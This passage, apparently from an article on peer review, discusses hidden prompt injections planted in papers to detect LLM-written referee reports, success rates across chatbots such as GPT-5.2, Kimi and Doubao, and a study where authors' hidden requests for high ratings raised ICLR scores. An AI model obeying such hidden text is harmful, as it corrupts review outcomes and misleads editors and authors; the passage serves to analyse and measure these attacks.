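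The journal has no such control over the chatbots that referees use. In the tests for *IntraGuard*, Kimi and Doubao discarded fully transparent text, so two of the existing methods never worked on them. When ChatGPT moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the average success rate across all seven methods fell from 39 to 19 per cent for refusals and from 57 to 39 per cent for phrases. The researchers attribute this to safety training, because GPT-5.2 identified the planted text as malicious and refused to follow it.

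The defensive uses of prompt injection are a poor reason for developers to leave the weakness in place, although *IntraGuard* argues that eliminating it entirely may not be desirable because those uses would be lost. A model cannot reliably tell whether an organiser or an author hid a piece of text, and authors can use the weakness too. When Rao and colleagues hid a request for a rating of 9 or 10 in 50 papers that ICLR had rejected, the average rating rose from 6.96 to 8.60.

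As models improve, the number of reviews caught will also become harder to interpret. If ICML repeats the exercise and catches fewer than 795 reviews, reviewers may have stopped using LLMs, or chatbots may have stopped following the hidden prompts. The organisers can partly correct for this by testing the prompts on current chatbots every year. If the success rate fell from 80 to 40 per cent, for example, the prompts would catch only about half as many reviews for the same amount of careless LLM use.
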